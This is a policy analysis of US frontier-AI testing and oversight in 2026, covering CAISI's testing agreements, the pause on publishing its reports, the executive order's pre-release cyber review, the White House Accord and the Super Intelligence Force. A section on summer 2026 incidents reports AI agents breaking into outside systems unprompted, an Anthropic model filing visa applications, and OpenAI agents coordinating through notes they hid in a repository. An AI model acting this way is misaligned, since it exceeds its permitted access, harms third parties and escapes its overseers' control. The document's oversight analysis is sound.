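The Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs developers' cooperation to test American closed models. The agreements it signed on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for evaluations before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies concerned with AI and national security, and test models in classified settings. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the information shared is meant to lead to "voluntary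 product improvements".

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first such agreements in 2024. A spokesperson said in May that those partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Five companies then had agreements, but Meta, which also develops frontier models, did not.

These arrangements go beyond what the plan required, since it mentioned neither tests before release nor versions without safeguards. CAISI had also completed more than 40 evaluations by then, a respectable number for a centre with so little money.

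A developer "may" give CAISI a version of its model without safeguards but does not have to, and any improvements that follow are voluntary. If CAISI found that an unreleased model could design a nerve agent, the agreements would let it warn the company, which could then fix the model or release it unchanged. Transformer concludes that American vetting has little influence on what happens. That conclusion is hard to check, because if a company quietly fixed a fault after a CAISI test, there would be no public record of it.

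Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements in May, soon after they were made, and did not explain why.

### The pause in publication

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the decision intensified debate in Washington about oversight.

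On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, asking them to let CAISI resume publishing its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

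The pause was partial or short. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out the same month. NIST also lists later work on GLM-5.3. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the company Scale published DualChem in October. DualChem is a benchmark for assessing models' chemistry risks and the first product of Scale's partnership with the centre. The Associated Press's November statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong.

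The public still doesn't get a full assessment of an American model. The assessments NIST has listed since June 2025 are of Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. The plan had asked for publication only of assessments of Chinese models, so this imbalance began before the pause.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed report on how a model attacks a power grid could help an attacker, and a company may not want rivals to learn about an unreleased product. But a government can withhold the dangerous details and still publish scores and general findings. Britain's institute published its results on Mythos Preview, an American model, and in 2024 the British and American institutes jointly published theirs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

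The centre has also stopped publishing tests of censorship. The GLM-5.2 assessment does not contain one, although the DeepSeek evaluation did and the plan asks for them. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick in August whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. National security is a weak reason to hide such results, since anyone can put the same questions to the model.

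Outsiders have also struggled to learn about the government's wider testing plans. After a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement in September with a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, over documents on its voluntary testing framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

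### Who the centre answers to

The centre formally belongs to NIST and the Commerce Department, but the White House has had a growing part in running it. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This account comes from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information.

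A month later the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The Information's story made the same main point and probably relied on different sources, because that outlet had spoken to a current White House official.

Critics fear that political staff could change or bury AI test findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press (AP) that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the testing. The AP article compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

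A White House official told The Information that the reasons for the move were poor coordination with the Commerce Department and the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. Others told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps funding. The argument for the move is serious because test results are useless if nobody with power reads them, and a centre with $10 million a year can easily be overlooked inside a large department.

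The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

Neither story shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the arrangement makes it easier to alter one unnoticed. Kratsios signed the plan, which aims at American dominance in AI, and he would now receive evidence that might be a reason to slow down. The centre also has no permanent director to object and no statute that guarantees its right to publish. Britain's institute also lacks statutory independence, because ministers never delivered the law they promised, but it regularly publishes unwelcome results about models from companies the government wants to attract.

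The centre could both report to the White House and publish its findings. If it had to release a summary of each evaluation within a fixed period, officials could still read the results early, but it would be much harder to suppress a result.

### The plan's other safety measures

By the Wilson Center's count, the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations with a public result by 27 August 2026. It had partly carried out 54 and was working on nine, while the other 33 had no publicly verifiable record. The Wilson Center found the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and slower progress on measures that needed money, construction or the agreement of others.

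In early 2026 CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance about automated benchmarks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August NIST added a draft four-stage method for organisations designing their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A third draft covers uplift, which is how much a model improves what a person can do compared with, for example, using only the internet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced this draft on 24 November, with comments open until February 2027.

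These drafts are useful, though none is binding. The one on uplift may be the most important because it deals with whether a model gives real help to someone planning harm. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations of AI that agencies buy through its USAi service. A poor score could lead an agency to decide against buying a model.

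The plan's testbeds have received more money. The National Science Foundation has funded some for farming, transport and disaster response, among other fields. In July NIST announced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on data that only NIST has, making it harder for developers to train on the test (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). These projects mostly measure how well AI performs in ordinary uses, as the plan intended.

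NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published its conclusions in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of the main federal guidelines on incident response as future work, so the change the plan asked for is still to come. In October the centre issued voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026). It covers incidents during training and evaluation, which is where OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face began.

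| Measure in the plan | Status | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of American frontier models | Begun | Agreements with five companies; more than 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026 |
| Tests of adversaries' models | Done several times | DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM; no backdoor search in the GLM-5.2 assessment |
| Published tests of Chinese censorship | Done in 2025, then apparently dropped | Included for DeepSeek, absent for GLM-5.2 |
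| Guidelines for agencies' own tests | Begun | Drafts on benchmarks and test design |
| Testbeds | Begun | Science foundation grants; NIST platform |
| AI incident response standards | Begun | Workshop and voluntary guidance; main guidelines not yet updated |
| Screening of DNA orders | No visible progress by late August 2026 | The 2024 framework still applies |
| DARPA programme, hackathon, AI-ISAC and research plan | Not settled | The Wilson Center's article gives no status for them |

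DNA screening lacks an enforcement mechanism. The Wilson Center also found no sign of the promised system for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers, though it says some work may be secret.

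## The US turn to voluntary review before release, June to December 2026

In its July 2025 action plan, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models but did not specify when. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary pre-release review led by the security agencies. By mid-October he had added a safety accord with six companies and a task force with 120 days to work out what the government should do next.

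### Why the White House acted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and claimed that it could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Federation of American Scientists. British testers found that the model could sometimes take over a whole simulated company network. By May, Anthropic had limited the release, arguing that the model was too powerful for the general public.

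This ability is hard to regulate because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can report it to the maker or use it to break in. If a developer releases such a model to everyone, both sides get it on the same day, and attackers may strike before a hospital can install a fix. If the developer withholds it, the flaws remain until another company's model finds them. The administration responded by letting the government and selected defenders use the model first.

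Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after the White House called off a signing. He still promised not to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation", but acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

### What agencies had to do

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives most of its tasks a lead agency and a deadline, while almost none of the action plan's testing measures had a deadline. The order's main tasks are listed below.

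| Task | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the defence of military and national security systems | Pentagon; Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Improve the defence of civilian federal systems; help states, hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools | Homeland Security | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for finding flaws with AI | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
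| Build a classified benchmark and set a threshold | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary review with developers | The same three | 1 August |
| Hire more cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

If several companies use powerful models to search the same popular program for flaws, its maintainers may receive hundreds of overlapping reports while nobody checks a less popular program that runs a water plant. Through the clearinghouse, the Treasury and its partners would coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real and decide which fixes should go out first. Trump also wants agencies to arrange early access to frontier models "where appropriate". A rural hospital may have nobody to act on what such a model finds, so it may benefit more from the clearinghouse.

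The order came without new money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include funds for the clearinghouse, and the agencies' resources and roles were unclear for technical work such as building the benchmark.

### From benchmark to release

Section 3 of the order describes the review, which would work like this:

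1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and keep it up to date.
2. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
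5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure.
6. The developer releases the model to the public when it chooses.

Under the order, a company can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its trusted partners get it. Some press accounts wrongly describe the 30 days as the period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might get it in November. A company that offered the government only three days would still be taking part. The order does not set how long partners have the model before the public does.

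A month is probably long enough to run an existing benchmark, but it may be too short if the testers find a problem. If they discovered on day 25 that the model could shut down a power grid, the developer could hardly fix it and let them test again before day 30. The government would then have to ask for more time, which the developer could refuse.

The order has further gaps. It does not entitle testers to a version of the model with its safeguards removed. It also provides for access to models that are already "covered" without explaining how officials find out that a model is covered. They would have to test it earlier or rely on the developer's own results.

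Trump wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This prevents agencies from using the section as a basis for compulsory approval, but it does not stop them from using other powers or Congress from passing a law. The Congressional Research Service points to a House bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

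### A threshold for hacking alone

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not be covered. The action plan had also asked for tests of chemical and biological dangers, which the testing agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 still allow. The order left that work in place but applied the more formal procedure only to cyber risk.

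The threshold covers loss of control a little better. A model needs some hacking skill to break out of a test environment, so a cyber threshold would probably catch many of the models most able to do so. But the benchmark measures how well a model can attack a system when asked, which would not necessarily show whether it attacks systems nobody told it to touch. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as whether a model follows human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

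The choice of officials reflects that shift. Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security lead the work, and NIST, where CAISI was then based, has only a consulting role. The NSA director must consult officials including the president's science adviser and the national cyber director about the threshold, but doesn't have to consult NIST.

The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects the most sensitive American ones, so it knows more than NIST about how real attacks work, and its staff can already handle secrets. These are good reasons to involve it, but it may also want to use the models it judges. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. That instruction gives the NSA a reason to set the threshold low, since a lower threshold would cover more models, and it can ask to see covered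 models early.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objects to the arrangement over accountability. She wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her objection is strongest for decisions that don't depend on secrets, such as which companies get early access.

### How free developers are to refuse

Developers can legally decline the review. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could therefore miss important models if a major developer stays out. Developers that take part gain a closer security relationship with the government, but may face probing questions about their training data, model design and internal test results.

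The government has also acted much more forcefully. In June it put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the controls "effectively" took the models off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available. After that, OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

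It isn't clear that OpenAI and Google cooperated because of what happened to Anthropic, since OpenAI had agreed to government testing two years earlier. Still, any company that considers refusing now knows that the government might block its product. This risk makes the voluntary review more effective than its written terms suggest, but also less fair, because a company can't look up what would trigger a block or how long it would last.

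Adam Thierer of R Street calls the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. He is right about the risk of arbitrary decisions. Biden's order had a published compute threshold and required only reports, so developers could tell whether they were covered and what they had to do. It is harder to judge whether the new system is more burdensome overall, because most developers have no duties under it and the evidence of compulsion comes mainly from one case.

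### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the review framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies to discuss it, and the companies agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and CBS News reported that it still had not done so by 10 September.

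Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework for models that are closed, "state-of-the-art" and a national security risk. One source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and companies should submit versions as close to launch as possible.

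Asking for nearly finished models lets testers examine what the public will get, but it means the review comes late. By then a company has usually planned its launch, and its staff may have been using the model for months. The framework reportedly requires secure facilities and detailed records of who uses a model under review, and limits employees' access to it. Nolan takes these to be the company's employees. If so, the government would for the first time have some influence over how a company uses an unreleased model internally, but only for the last 30 days before release.

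The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. This makes little difference for Chinese models, since a Chinese company is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and American testers can download the weights after release. The omission matters more for American open-weight models, for which review before release is most useful because nobody can recall published weights.

Smaller developers fear that a few large companies are shaping the rules in private, and that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that publish weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review, so the reviews could hurt companies that had no way to take part. But a company outside the framework also avoids the delay and the questions, which helps it catch up.

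### What secrecy protects

Forlini found it unclear whether the White House kept the framework private for national security or to avoid outside comments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that rules meant to protect the public do not work if only technology companies know them.

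There are reasonable arguments for keeping some of it secret. If the benchmark's tasks were public, developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer measure real ability. A developer trying to avoid review could also tune its model to score just under a published threshold. The tasks may involve unfixed flaws or reveal which attacks worry the NSA most. Companies will share more about an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep the details confidential. The Congressional Research Service adds that pooling details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target, which is a reason to tell outsiders little about what is stored there.

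These arguments justify hiding the test questions and the results that would help an attacker, but not the procedure. The White House could publish which kinds of model the framework covers, who carries out the review, how a company becomes a trusted partner, and how many models officials have reviewed, without revealing any test tasks. Keeping the procedure secret also does little to stop developers from gaming it, because the largest ones have already seen it.

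In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so the federation suggests that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors as a check. They would come from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the same agencies. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials with security clearance would keep the final decision.

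Under the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional power company, for example, could then see whether it qualifies for early access to a model that might find flaws in its systems. At present it has no way to tell, and it may never learn that it was passed over.

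Publishing the criteria would have few drawbacks and reveal no secrets, so it is the easier half of the proposal to defend. The outside assessors would help less than the proposal suggests. They would be independent of the developers but not of the Pentagon, which funds them and includes the NSA. They would also need time, as the federation admits, and the review lasts 30 days at most. They could be most useful in checking the benchmark, which they can do before any company submits a model.

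### The incidents of summer 2026

Mythos had raised the worry that people would use models to attack computers. In July and August, developers disclosed that their own models had attacked computers without being told to. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported similar cases, and Meta did the same in early August. By late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and got into other organisations' systems.

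The causes varied. In Meta's case, an outside testing company had mistakenly given the model internet access when setting up the test environment. The testing company said the model had not escaped from a secure environment. The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access on purpose, and it counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had turned off important safeguards for these tests. Researchers still did not fully understand why the models acted against real targets.

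OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents cooperated. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial solutions and divided up the work.

The review in Executive Order 14409 would probably not have prevented any of this. The agents in OpenAI's case started leaving notes a month before Trump signed the order, while the company was testing an unreleased model. Under the August framework, officials would see a model only when it was nearly ready to launch. Catching such failures requires monitoring inside the company during training and testing, and a duty to report any problems found.

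### The White House Accord

Trump's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement about what happens inside AI companies. He signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both accepted Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

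The text takes up about one page. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix any problems.
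- **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **A committee of independent directors** receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with each layer meant to catch what the one before it missed or ignored. If a model got onto the internet during a test, the monitoring should raise an alarm. If the monitoring failed, the internal team should find out why, and if managers didn't want to hear about it, the auditor and the directors should still be told. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

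The accord covers more than the government's earlier measures. It applies during training, whereas the August framework reportedly covers only models close to launch, and it mentions alignment, which the action plan did not discuss for American models. Its outside audit and board committee also go further than the 2023 commitments, which did not specify who inside a company was responsible for keeping them.

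The accord has no deadline, so a company that has not hired an auditor by 2028 will not have broken it. No regulator checks whether the layers exist, and there is no penalty if they don't. There is also no standard for the auditor to apply. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is poor, for example because the monitoring covers only models on sale. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under audit will help decide what counts as passing.

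Reports under the four layers go no further than the company's own directors, and none goes to the government or the victim. If an accord of this kind had been in force in June, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, OpenAI could have complied fully and still waited until September to tell Australia.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, but the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is short enough to fit both descriptions, and which proves more accurate will depend on whether anyone outside the companies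 ever sees an audit. A law could require companies to disclose audits to outsiders, as Illinois will from 2028, though Congress may override the Illinois law before then.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay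 Clayton*, 2026).

Trump created the group to keep America ahead in AI and to protect and improve Americans' lives. He wants it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not specify its powers. A task force can't fine a company or demand a model just because the president created it, but its members' agencies have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, the Pentagon can decide whose models to buy, and Bessent's department shares the lead on the review under the June order.

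According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. That period therefore ends about 12 February 2027, or about 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement.

At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a risk report from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". This is broader than the June order, which dealt only with cyber capabilities. The third area could include models that act against their developers' wishes, though so far it is only a heading.

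The agenda already included incidents, the first of which involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.

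An incident reporting system would fill the accord's largest gap. The US action plan had no such measure for developers, and the state laws send reports to state officials, who can do little about an attack on a federal agency. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so for now developers do not have to use the system or meet a deadline for reporting to it. The California and New York laws set fixed deadlines, but the task force's warning gives no deadline after which a report counts as "delayed".

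Developers also have reasons to hesitate before reporting a break-in by their own model. A report could lead to a lawsuit or another block on the company's products. In the June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main computer crime law generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, so it fits a criminal with an AI tool much better than a developer whose test went wrong. A company's lawyers may still advise caution. Anthropic might have a further worry, since Michael works for the department that effectively blacklisted it in February. Aviation safety regulators address similar fears by promising not to punish most people who promptly report their own mistakes. The task force could do the same and threaten only companies that hide incidents.

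### Trump on guardrails

Trump's remarks leave open what he would do with the task force's advice. On 13 September he warned against slowing AI down but did not rule out some guardrails (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). A day later he played down the need for new guardrails, while prominent AI leaders asked for more government oversight (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, 2026).

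In a CBS interview in early November, shortly after the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was open to working on them with Democrats. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as a possible change from his earlier preference for letting companies police themselves. The change is smaller than it may seem, given what he said in September. The offer to Democrats could matter more, because they take control of the House in January, a few weeks before the task force's time runs out.

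Trump's one condition, according to Reuters, was that any rules not drop America to "a deep second position", and he claimed that China does not restrict AI in this way. China does require a government security assessment before chatbots launch, but his claim is closer to the truth for dangerous cyber abilities, which that assessment does not measure.

American testers put one leading Chinese open-weight model about four months behind American models in cyber ability. If a compulsory review delayed every American release by the full 30 days, it would use up about a quarter of that lead, which supports his concern about speed. But this assumes that the developer does nothing useful in the meantime. A company that finished its own checks while the government tested the model would lose much less time.
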